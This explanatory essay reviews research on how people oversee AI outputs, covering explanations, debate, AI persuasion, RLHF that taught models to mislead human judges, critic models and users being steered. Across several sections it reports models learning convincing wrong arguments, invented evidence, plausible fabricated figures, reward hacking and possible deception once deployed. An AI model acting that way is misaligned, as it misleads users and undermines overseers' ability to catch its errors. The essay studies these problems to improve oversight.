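Higher pay didn't solve the problem either. Jain and colleagues offered some raters double pay if they got at least 80% of their answers right. Among raters without AI help, those offered the bonus scored 67.1% on the sentences the AI had misjudged, compared with about 61% for those who weren't, so they seem to have tried harder. But raters offered the bonus who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did much worse on these sentences than unassisted raters offered the same bonus. Extra effort would reveal a path through a wall in the mazes, but with a plausible argument it may only mean reading the argument more carefully.

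### How practice changed the result

Jain and colleagues then opened the evidence display to everyone in the pool, including people who had already taken part. On the 280 difficult sentences, the majority vote was right 84.5% of the time. Replacing the AI's verdicts with these votes raised accuracy across the full set to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for the unassisted votes.

Some of that improvement may have come from practice. In a final round, raters without help scored 74.1% individually on the difficult sentences, up from 67.3%. Evidence no longer made a clear difference. Combining the AI with majority votes gave 90.3% across the full set when raters had no help and 90.5% when they had evidence.

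The full display of evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence now lowered individual accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. The raters had become much better than the AI on these sentences, and they lost some of that advantage each time they were persuaded to change a right answer. An explanation that helps beginners can therefore make more experienced raters less accurate.

The warning applies mainly to cases that reach a person because the assistant is unsure. The AI was much more accurate on the other sentences, where following it would usually have been right, so reviewers need not always be kept from seeing its reasoning. Evidence without a verdict also leaves the user with nothing to ratify, so she has to reach her own conclusion.

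### A study in which explanations did little harm

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) used a task closer to a veto. They showed 208 people eight claims each, along with an AI's verdict on each claim and how certain it was, as a percentage. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the AI's verdict or "do more research". One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and the third saw neither. Everyone could open the two documents the AI had based its verdict on.

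Participants used 32% of wrong verdicts when the AI explained its uncertainty, 39% when it explained the verdict, and 36% when it explained neither. For right verdicts, the figures were 71%, 76% and 73%. None of the differences between groups was statistically significant. If choosing more research counts as a veto, participants vetoed 61% to 68% of wrong verdicts and 24% to 29% of right ones.

This result seems to conflict with the results from Jain and colleagues, possibly because the two studies made different comparisons. Warren and colleagues showed everyone a verdict, so they measured only what an explanation added to it. Jain and colleagues compared people who saw reasoning and a verdict with people who saw no AI output. The harm they found could have come from the verdict, the reasoning or the combination, although the verdict alone did not clearly lower accuracy.

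Other features of the task made the AI easy to resist. Half of its verdicts were wrong, a much higher rate than a useful assistant would have. Participants could choose more research without having to do any. The explanations quoted the documents, so people could compare them with the originals. With 208 participants, the study could also have missed a small harmful effect.

Among participants who saw neither explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. People with explanations read less without accepting significantly more wrong verdicts, so the explanations may have saved them some effort. But if an explanation quoted selectively, they would be less likely to open the document and find what it had left out. Warren and colleagues mention this risk.

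People who trusted the AI more also tended to use its explanations more and the documents less. The correlations were weak and do not show which came first. Some participants took numbers as a sign that a document was credible, although the researchers had removed the names of the sources.

An early pilot suggests that the wording of the question matters too. When researchers asked a few people whether each claim was true, the participants often concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers wanted to study how people used the AI, so they changed the question to whether to use its verdict. Owners face the same kind of question on a ratification screen. An owner asked "Do you accept this verdict?" may focus on the assistant, but may focus on the tariff if asked "Is this figure right?"

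### Hearing one side or both

An assistant that argues only for its own conclusion leaves the owner to think of the objections herself. One alternative is *debate*, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Each AI is meant to expose the other's errors, so the person doesn't have to find them alone.

A simple model shows what debate can achieve. Measure the owner's belief in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that an answer is right. Suppose that any competent argument moves her by $s$ towards its side, that a true argument moves her by an extra $t$, and that a false one moves her by $t$ less. If she hears only one side, a right conclusion moves her by $s+t$ towards the truth, and a wrong one moves her by $s-t$ away from it. If she hears both sides and the effects add up, the net movement towards the truth is

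$$(s+t)-(s-t)=2t.$$

When an owner hears both sides of a debate, general persuasive skill ($s$) cancels out and only the advantage of being right ($t$) remains. With $s=1$ and $t=0.2$, an undecided owner who hears only the argument for a wrong answer ends up 69% confident in it. If she hears both sides, she ends up 60% confident in the right answer. If $t$ is zero, she stays undecided after hearing both.

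*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found little sign of such an advantage for the truth in one-sided conversations. In the study, 3,996 Americans talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. It could substantially raise or lower belief, with no consistent advantage for the truth across several models. People rated the model as more informative when it promoted the theory. However, large changes of mind were more common when it argued against the theory, and later corrections reversed the effect of the false arguments.

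Human experiments on debate have given mixed results. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that neither one nor two rounds of debate helped people answer hard questions about a text. But in 2023, Michael and colleagues reported that debate helped people supervise unreliable experts. In 2024, Khan and colleagues reported that more persuasive AI debaters led to more truthful answers. This suggests that being right can become a bigger advantage as debaters get more persuasive. Jain and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the debaters know something the judge does not, and otherwise does little.

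In the study's own debate condition, raters saw two complete outputs from the fact-checking assistant, one concluding that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. The study found no evidence of over-reliance, but also no benefit. Raters' overall accuracy was 64.9%, slightly below the 67.3% of people without help, and the difference could be due to chance. Debate did not clearly help or harm accuracy, whether or not the AI had judged the sentence correctly.

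This could mean that the two arguments cancelled each other out, as they do in the model when $t$ is close to zero, or that people ignored them and so could not be misled. The raters had to read twice as much text as with the next longest display. This was a weak test of debate because the assistant had no training in arguing both sides, neither output answered the other, and the raters could search the web for themselves.

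Milder versions of the idea have had similar results. When Bansal and colleagues explained the AI's two most likely answers instead of only the top one, accuracy did not clearly improve. In the earlier experiment by Recchia's team, people who read an argument for each answer did about as well as the model alone. The hotel owner has not read the references, so two assistants that have could tell her a lot, but she would still have to judge which one had described them fairly.

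### How persuasive current systems are

Experiments on explanations mostly use assistants that are meant to be accurate. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), from the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, studied persuasion instead. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again.

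The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. They had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000. Compared with a neutral conversation, they moved people's average agreement by 8.3 points. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points further. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group of persuaders.

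In a final experiment, people could give any part of a real £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a professional fundraiser. The fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

The AI's advantage seems to come largely from the amount of information it provides. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to replies of human length and speed, its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. The limited AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

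Across groups of persuaders, the average number of claims closely tracked how persuasive they were, more closely than the number of accurate claims did. This is a correlation between group averages, so it does not prove that extra claims caused the persuasion. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated ($r = 0.05$) with how strongly people felt their partner had lied or made things up.

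Hackenburg and colleagues mention the risk that AI could sway the people who audit it, but they did not test this, and their results are only indirect evidence about ratification. Policy opinions and donations have no answer key, so changing one's mind isn't necessarily an error, and there is no catch rate to calculate. Participants earned nothing for finding a false claim. They talked to a system instructed to persuade them, whereas the hotel owner's assistant should tell her what is wrong with the report. Training can make a model more convincing without such instructions, but the experiments did not examine that. The owner can also open the references, and an average shift of a few points on a scale does not show how many people would reverse a yes-or-no decision.

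In the experiments on attitudes, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. This decline gives the owner little protection, because she would already have signed the contract by then.

A review with more claims is also harder for her to check, because each claim takes time. Suppose a review contains one false claim that undermines its conclusion, and she has time to check five claims chosen at random. If the review makes 12 claims, she has a 42% chance of finding the false one. If it makes 37, her chance falls to 14%, and the longer review may also be more convincing.

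## Training on what users accept

When the hotel owner accepts a verdict, a developer can use her acceptance to train a reward model to predict which heating reports pass a review, then train the system that writes the reports on the reward model's scores. The developer may also train the assistant on which of its reviews she ratifies. If she misses a mistake, the data doesn't show it, so a wrong verdict that she accepts earns as much reward as a right one.

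### Why the catch rate can fall

A catch rate is an average over different kinds of error, and training changes how common each kind is. Suppose the assistant gets 100 of 1,000 verdicts wrong. Sixty of the errors are easy to see, such as a total that doesn't add up, and the owner catches 80% of them. The other 40 are hard to see, such as a correct calculation for the wrong size of building, and she catches 10%. She catches 48 of the easy errors and 4 of the hard ones, so her catch rate is 52%.

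If training corrects every error the owner vetoed and leaves the rest, the next version makes 12 easy errors and 36 hard ones. She is as careful as before but catches only about 13 of the 48, so her catch rate falls to 28%. After another round of training, it falls to 15%.

The training has still helped the owner, because fewer errors now get past her. But a developer who relied on the original catch rate would underestimate how many verdicts are still wrong. The owner now vetoes about 1.3% of verdicts. If she were still catching 52% of errors, this would mean that about 25 verdicts in 1,000 were wrong, but the actual number is 48.

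Training can also produce new hidden errors. Suppose the assistant can't find a source for the cost of the pipework. The owner accepts the item half the time if the assistant admits this, and 90% of the time if it gives a plausible figure instead. Training on acceptance therefore favours giving the figure, even if it is usually wrong.

Leike and colleagues reproduce an extreme example from Atari games, in which an agent trained against a reward model that no longer received human feedback. The agent's score according to the reward model kept rising while its real game score fell sharply. Continued feedback helps only with exploits that the user can spot.

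### Wrong answers that became more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens with human judges. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual name for reward modelling with language models.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers had access to the story and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests. No participant had AI help or knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

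The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two models. In a pilot study for the programming task, people mostly ran a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
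|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first reading setup, the catch rate therefore fell from 59% to 35%. People approved 6 to 14 percentage points more answers overall after training, although the models had barely become more accurate. The table counts only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the catch rate can't have fallen because the model stopped getting questions with easily caught errors wrong. People didn't try less hard either, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training and spent slightly longer testing the programs written after training.

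Before training, a model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which exposed its error. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. Its programs also became harder to read, so people had to rely on their own tests. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The version from before training passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but often failed the evaluator's first test.

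When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers directly, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests the flawed reward caused the problem. The models had only about 7 billion parameters, and one was Llama 2, from 2023, so the percentages don't show how often current systems mislead people.

### A rebuttal and what it leaves standing

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious problems with the reading task. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but the software cut them to fewer than 500 before passing them to the model. According to a check with GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was never given the story, so it could reward arguments for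 sounding right but could not check them against the text.

Chandna and colleagues reran the Chatbot Arena version with full stories, a newer model that could read them, and a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near the 50% expected from guessing. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain models for the other two setups. In the programming task, the software also cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but the team would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

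In *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the rebuttal, Wen's team replied that popular training software commonly cuts off long texts. They defended hiding the story from the reward model as realistic, since people with little time cannot check every answer against a long reference either. The original study had mentioned neither choice, although it claimed to test ordinary training.

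The rebuttal seriously weakens the experiment as evidence that ordinary training misleads people. It also shows that the danger is greatest when the reward model never sees the evidence. Such a model is in much the same position as a hotel owner who ratifies a review without opening any references. In both cases, approval depends only on how plausible the argument is. When the evidence can affect the reward, being right becomes a better strategy for earning it.

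The remaining errors may have become more convincing even though accuracy rose, but nobody measured this in the corrected setup. Suppose the share of wrong answers that users accepted had risen there as much as in the original setup, from 46.7% to 70.2%. Because accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, the share of all answers that were both wrong and accepted would still have fallen from about 24% to 20%. Training could therefore improve the overall result even while weakening the user's veto.

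Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead. They note that this has happened in real products optimised for user feedback, which they distinguish from feedback by hired annotators. A user's ratification is user feedback, so the rebuttal is less reassuring about a user veto than about paid raters.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) gives further evidence that evaluators can approve of less honest responses. After RLHF, evaluators gave more than 80% of a model's responses the top rating. But on the Marketplace benchmark, the responses also contained more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). These measurements describe the responses' language, so they do not show that people accepted more false conclusions.

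### Critics that help people find flaws

An assistant can counter this by pointing out errors the user would have missed. In the trial by Saunders and colleagues, labellers with machine-written critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries. To check whether labellers had accepted false alarms because a model suggested them, the researchers asked the people who had written deliberately misleading summaries to judge the criticisms. These writers considered 71% of the assisted labellers' criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted labellers'. Assisted labellers therefore recorded more valid criticisms per summary (0.96 instead of 0.62), but also more invalid ones (about 0.39 instead of 0.23).

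These critics had learned by imitating criticisms that people wrote, so the experiment did not test a critic trained on what people accept. As models got larger, their answers became harder to criticise, but their ability to criticise those answers improved faster. Saunders and colleagues did not know whether this would still hold if models were trained with reinforcement learning to write both the answers and the critiques.

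McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used human ratings to train CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to review code. Contractors planted subtle bugs in code and described each one, then rated several critiques of the code. The descriptions helped them reward critiques that found a real problem rather than ones that merely sounded expert. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse, probably because raters agreed less about which critiques were good.

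CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than contractors working alone, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. In another condition, contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could keep, edit or delete them. They often vetoed individual claims by deleting comments, and less often added comments of their own.

Contractors working with the critic wrote more comprehensive reviews than contractors working alone, but these were no more comprehensive than the critic's own. Because the contractors could veto the critic's comments, their reviews contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than the critic's, though more than those by contractors alone.

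McAleese and colleagues also applied the critic to ChatGPT training data that a contractor had already rated "flawless". In 24% of the cases where the critic reported a problem, contractors who saw its critique found a flaw that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, other contractors gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The gap suggests that human approval had let serious errors into the training data. It doesn't measure how much the critic improved anyone's judgement, because the critic had selected the suspicious cases.

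The researchers did not test whether training on critic-assisted ratings produces a better coding model. They warn that critics can remove some human biases while adding others, and that consistent biases may harm training. A reward model can average out raters' scattered mistakes, but if a critic leads them all to the same mistake, the reward model will learn it.

### Training for answers people can check

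In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to make the answers themselves easier to judge. They used school maths problems with known answers. A model trained only to get the answer right became very accurate, but people with limited time found its solutions hard to check.

They therefore added a smaller model, the *verifier*, which estimates whether a solution is correct. The larger model, the *prover*, has two roles. In its helpful role, it gets the highest reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and in its sneaky role, for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. The verifier then trains on both kinds of solution, and the process repeats.

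If $v$ is how convincing the verifier finds a solution, the reward $r$ in the helpful role satisfies

$$r(v_1,\text{correct}) > r(v_2,\text{wrong})\quad\text{for all } v_1, v_2.$$

Even an unconvincing correct solution therefore earns more than a convincing wrong one. A reward based only on acceptance does the opposite.

As training went on, people became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky ones. Learning to convince a small model thus carried over to convincing people. The helpful prover also solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness, a gap the researchers call a *legibility tax*.

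The method needs known answers to separate helpful solutions from sneaky ones. A developer could supply them for the tariffs and arithmetic in a heating report, but only the owner could say whether she would accept six weeks of closure.

### Errors that pass from step to step

In recursive reward modelling, each trained system helps the user evaluate the next, so an error in one step can affect later ones. Leike and colleagues left open whether such errors accumulate. As a simple illustration, suppose each of $k$ steps has a probability $p$ of introducing an error, the errors are independent, and nobody corrects them. The chance of at least one error is

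$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each of five steps has an independent 7% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 30%. Independence is a strong assumption, because related models may share a blind spot. If all five steps always failed together, the chance would be only 7%, but no step could catch an error in another.

Correction between steps can greatly reduce the chance of error. If a check removes 80% of errors before the next step begins, the chance of an error falls to 1.4% per step and 7% over five steps. If the check also spoils 2% of correct results, the chance over five steps is 15%.

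Errors may also grow or shrink as they pass through the chain. Let $E_k$ be the size of the error after step $k$, $b$ the new error that each step adds, and $m$ the multiplier on the error inherited from the step before:

$$E_k = b + mE_{k-1}.$$

These examples start with no error. If each step halves the error it inherits ($m=0.5$), the total never reaches $2b$. If each step passes the error on unchanged ($m=1$), the total is $5b$ after five steps. If each step increases the inherited error by half ($m=1.5$), the total is about $13b$ after five steps.

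Leike and colleagues suggest dampening errors by using groups of agents or by training agents to look for and counteract mistakes. They argue that if the accumulated error stays within a limit and each step of reward modelling works, one could reason from each agent to the next, as in a proof by induction. The user's veto could also correct errors between steps, but it is weakest against errors she cannot see, the same errors that earlier training on her acceptance leaves in place.

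### Whether evaluation stays easier than generation

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike argues for assisted evaluation on the grounds that judging work is usually easier than producing it. He notes that people can compare smartphones without being able to build one, and that many mathematical problems have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check. If AI output is similar, a person with an assistant has an advantage over an equally capable system producing the work. The assistant can search for a flaw, and the person only has to confirm it.

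He also uses peer review as an example. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, may take over 1,000 hours, while reviewing it takes about 12. Yet in an experiment, separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. The 77% figure is weaker support than it seems, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time. Agreement also doesn't show that either committee was right, since both could fall for the same persuasive error.

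Leike acknowledges several exceptions. Buyers can rarely tell whether a nutritional supplement works, and poor products often flood the market. Work designed to mislead may be much harder to judge than honest work. Finding a deliberately hidden flaw in a program without running it could take longer than rewriting the program. He also expects models to learn to fool human evaluators at some point, but thinks an imperfect measure can remain useful for a while.

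Critics doubt that evaluators will recognise that point when it comes. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who check a few examples may see only improvement, because the same convincing errors can fool them. Another objection is that some claims are easy to make but hard to refute. Someone can quickly assert that a large number is prime, while an opponent may have to find a divisor to prove them wrong. Leike replies that a system could explain the statistical tests it used, and people could accept those as evidence.

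Leike's answer is less complete when a system reaches correct conclusions it cannot explain. He discusses an AI that accurately predicts how a new drug will affect the body but can't explain why the drug works. An equally capable assistant would not help people judge the drug's safety, and human trials could miss side effects that develop slowly. Rejecting the drug for lack of evidence, as he would reject unsupported code, could mean losing a good one. He thinks automated alignment research could accept such losses because it would not compete directly with less cautious systems in a market.

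Leike's position depends on assistants finding and reporting the important flaws, and on people being able to check those reports and reject what remains unsupported. Training the assistant on what users accept could undermine this, for instance if users prefer reviews that raise fewer problems. The critics' position depends on persuasion being easier to learn than correctness, and on assistants missing the same errors as the people they help. The accuracy gain found by Chandna and colleagues shows that training can favour correctness when the evidence is available, but it doesn't show what happens when nobody can supply it.

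A direct test would be to train one system on assisted ratings and another on unassisted ratings, then compare how well each does the task. McAleese and colleagues called this the ideal evaluation of a critic but considered it too expensive. A cheaper precaution is to measure the user's catch rate again after each round of training, using errors made by the new version.

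## Conclusions about what the user wants

No document can prove the hotel owner wrong about what she meant the way a tariff sheet can prove her wrong about a price. Suppose she asked how to replace the gas heating, assuming the hotel would stay open during the work. The heating report recommends a plan that closes it for six weeks, and the assistant concludes that the report answers her question. If she vetoes that conclusion because she meant something else, the assistant has no better evidence of her meaning than she does.

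The user's veto rests partly on knowledge, because she knows things about her intentions that she never wrote down, although an assistant with access to her emails could learn many of them. It also rests on authority. Even a perfectly informed assistant could not decide on its own whether lower bills are worth six weeks of closure, because that depends on what she is willing to accept.

In the online discussion of their work on human-AI complementarity, Bridgers and colleagues conceded that calling humans more "accurate" about their own values may mislead, and that they could have called humans the source of information about those values. Their standard is still what people would endorse under the best conditions. A tired user's click on "accept" may fall well short of that standard, so it matters how closely what people accept matches what they would have judged without the assistant.

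### Choice blindness

*Choice blindness* is the failure to notice that someone has replaced one's choice with another. In a 2005 experiment, Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of faces, then secretly swapped the photographs. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and often gave detailed reasons for choices they had not made. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tests the same kind of swap on the comparisons developers use to train reward models.

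Fifty people recruited online each read 20 pairs of AI responses and picked the better one in each pair. For half of the pairs, a new page showed a single response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. For four of those ten pairs, the page showed the response the person had rejected.

Participants pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of theirs. Each swap was in effect a planted error about the participant's own preference, and the right answer was the choice they had just made. AI raters sorted the justifications by what each one referred to, and Wu reports a manual check of the results.

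| What the justification referred to | Number of swaps |
|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 |
| Details of the response the person had chosen | 69 |
| Details of the response the person had rejected | 42 |
| Nothing specific to either response | 71 |

In one of the 42 cases, a participant had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the rejected answer, which claimed Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the night sky aside from the moon and sun. The participant praised this answer as "specific and accurate" and repeated the claim about brightness.

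The 69 justifications that matched the original choice suggest that many people kept their preference even though they did not object when it was recorded wrongly. Nine people who never objected during the task described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards. Not objecting to a swap therefore does not always mean that someone changed their mind, but a reward model trained on the recorded choices would learn the wrong preference either way.

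The texts were unfamiliar to the participants and didn't concern matters they cared about. Participants agreed with the data set's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, so many of the pairs were probably close calls. People seem to notice more reversals when they already hold a view. Wu cites earlier experiments on moral attitudes in which participants detected between a third and a half of the reversals. Participants were also asked to explain a choice, whereas users of a ratification screen are asked to make a decision.

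The hotel owner would probably notice if the assistant claimed that she wanted to close for the winter. She is more likely to miss a small change in a summary of her wishes. If she wrote that running costs matter a lot, and the review opens with "You said that running costs matter most", she may accept the new ranking and judge the whole report by it.

### Criteria that change while people grade

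People also revise their preferences for good reasons. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues observed nine practitioners, all of whom had built products on language models, as they used EvalGen, a tool for evaluating a model's outputs. The outputs came from a model prompted to pick out well-known people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. EvalGen suggested evaluation criteria, which participants could edit and add to. Participants then graded outputs with a thumbs up or down, and the tool selected automatic checks that matched their grades.

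Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria once they had seen new kinds of bad output. The same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had, which Shankar and colleagues call *criteria drift*. Two of them had required every entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require it only of most entities. Another participant, who had to rethink the rule against hashtags when the model turned "#Nike" into "Nike", said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

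The owner's unassisted judgement is therefore an imperfect measure of what she wants. She can't object to a six-week closure before she knows one is possible, and if she changes her ranking on page 90, the new ranking may better reflect her wishes. Consistent grades can also be misleading, as when one participant twice gave a bad grade to match earlier grades without believing the output was bad.

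However, participants who moved from "all" to "most" may have realised that the strict rule was unreasonable, or they may have lowered their standards to what the model could do. A similar doubt applies to EvalGen's suggestions. Eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised that the suggested criteria reflected what they wanted, but seven had asked for suggestions before grading anything. Some may have already wanted these criteria, while others may have come to want them after seeing the list. The study had only nine participants, sessions of up to 40 minutes and no comparison group, so it shows that criteria drift happens but not how common it is.

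### Suggestions that move subjective labels

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a larger experiment that did have comparison groups. In it, 410 online workers labelled excerpts from community conversations. The main task used 200 quotes from New Yorkers talking about COVID-19 and vaccination, with 20 possible labels such as "not wanting to get the virus". Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. One group worked without help, while others saw labels GPT-4 had suggested and could accept or reject them.

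Majorities chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had proposed when people could not see its suggestions, and 81% to 87%, depending on the display, when they could. People who saw the suggestions did not work faster, but they were more confident in their answers.

If seeing a suggestion never put people off a label they would have chosen anyway, these figures imply that roughly 40 of every 81 to 87 accepted labels, or just under half, were ones a majority would have chosen unaided. A researcher who knew only that people had accepted a suggestion could therefore infer little about whether they would have thought of it themselves.

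The suggestions also changed what a reader would conclude about the community. Unassisted majorities found "basing decisions on data" in 4 of the 200 quotes, while majorities who had seen GPT-4's suggestions found it in 19.

GPT-4 may have identified themes that the workers had missed, in which case some of the change was an improvement. Schroeder and colleagues repeated the experiment with suggestions from another model, Llama 3.1, and measured agreement with an F1 score, on which 1 is a perfect match. Compared with the majority view of unassisted people, GPT-4 scored 0.47 and Llama 0.44. Compared with people who had seen its suggestions, each model scored 0.79, although the two models scored only 0.62 against each other. People thus moved towards whichever model's suggestions they had seen. Better reading of the quotes could explain part of this, but measuring how much would require comparing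 the two assisted groups directly.

The workers were also labelling other people's words. The New Yorkers who had spoken could have said which labels fitted their reasons for getting vaccinated, but the experiment used the majority view of outsiders as its standard. People might resist a wrong suggestion more firmly when it concerns their own motives.

### Influence without a verdict

An AI assistant may influence a user's conclusion even when it leaves out its own verdict. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, had ChatGPT-5.1 write a detailed critique of a research paper without rating it. Four people working in AI or security research read the critique and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. On this scale, 5 is just below the threshold for acceptance and 6 is just above it. The conference's reviewers, who had not worked from a shared AI critique,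 had given the paper 3, 6, 6 and 8.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the critique may have anchored the four ratings near the borderline. The exercise covered only one paper, and the two sets of ratings came from different people. The original reviewers gave their final ratings after the authors replied to them, and two of the four new raters consulted the manuscript as well as the critique. The researchers also picked this paper partly because its reviewers disagreed, so a new group would probably have disagreed less even without AI. If half of all reviewers would call the paper borderline, four chosen at random would all do so about one time in 16.

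When the researchers asked ChatGPT to rate the paper from its own critique, it gave an 8, so the four were not simply guessing the AI's verdict. If the critique influenced them, it did so by determining which strengths and weaknesses they had in mind. A review that lists four weak points in the heating report could affect the owner in the same way, even if she never sees a conclusion.

A second assistant may not restore the missing range of views. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI reviews generated for 60 papers resembled one another more than human reviews of the same papers did. Different AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores.

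### Learning or steering

If a user's view changes after she reads the review, she may have learned something or been steered. She has learned something if the change depends on what she would count as a reason. If it depends instead on something she wouldn't count as a reason, such as which plan the review presented first, or on her not knowing a fact she would have counted as one, she has been steered.

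Suppose she first wanted the lowest running costs and now prefers a more expensive plan that keeps the hotel open. Perhaps she learned that the cheap plan would close it for six weeks. Or perhaps the assistant spent three paragraphs on the closure and one line on the savings, and didn't mention that the work could be done in November, when most rooms are empty. She would click the same button in both cases, and might feel equally sure. Every sentence in the one-sided review could also be true, so checking the facts would not reveal that the assistant had steered her.

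One possible test is to show her the best argument for the cheap plan, including the November date, and see whether she still endorses the change. If she switches back, her earlier acceptance depended on hearing only one side. Otherwise, she has kept her new view despite the objection most likely to change her mind. But the test fails if both arguments leave out the same thing, such as noise. And if she has no firm preference, she may side with whichever argument she read last, which a tester could check by reversing the order on similar questions.

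Charlie Steiner, who challenged Bridgers and colleagues in the online discussion, argued a more basic point, that people's conclusions are sensitive to fairly arbitrary changes in what they read and how the arguments are framed. If so, there may be no neutral way to present both plans, and no single answer that the user would give after hearing both sides. The accurate record would then be that the user is undecided, which a yes-or-no veto cannot express.

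A second test is to ask her again after a delay, without showing her the verdict. This removes the pressure to finish the evening's work and some of the effect of fluent prose. But it doesn't reliably distinguish steering from learning, because people can forget good reasons and the effects of steering can last. Wu cites experiments in which swapped choices between faces carried over into later choices, and secretly reversed political answers shifted people's voting intentions. A fairer version would let the owner reread the costs and dates, but not the recommendation, before she answers again.

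The third test is whether she would still endorse the change if she knew how the assistant had reached its conclusion. She might withdraw her acceptance if she learned that a heating installer supplied the assistant, or that it had compared only three plans. The disclosure has to include something that bears on her reasons. When Schroeder and colleagues added a note that the suggested labels came from AI, people still adopted most of them. A conclusion with a suspicious origin can also be correct, since the installer's assistant may have told her about a real closure that she was right to care about.

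All three tests are better at showing that a user was steered than at confirming that the user learned something, because a user may stand by a changed view to seem consistent, like the participant who graded to match earlier grades. The tests also take time, so they suit major decisions, such as a heating contract, better than minor ones, such as the report's font.

In a choice blindness experiment, the response a participant chose is secretly swapped for one they rejected. After revealing the swap, researchers could show participants both responses again, with an argument for each, and ask which they preferred. Some might return to their original choice. Others might prefer the one they had rejected, for a reason they could defend, in which case the deception would have led them to a view they endorse.

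### Predicting the user's answer

An assistant that is capable enough might not need to ask the owner at all. Steiner objected that an AI able to predict its reviewers' responses could use the prediction as its feedback and skip the meeting. Similarly, an assistant that knows the owner's bookings, accounts and past complaints might predict that she would reject a six-week closure and remove the plan before she saw it.

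Steiner also doubted the usual remedy for unreliable answers, which is to give people more time, better incentives and help with their reasoning. People are inconsistent even in settings that seem neutral, and some may regard their snap judgements as important to who they are. He preferred AI that learns a notion of human values that is robust to inconsistency and disagreement.

Bridgers and colleagues replied that people would still have to check the predictions, and keep checking them as values change. They added that an AI that could predict human preferences perfectly might still deceive people, for example by behaving differently once it is in use.

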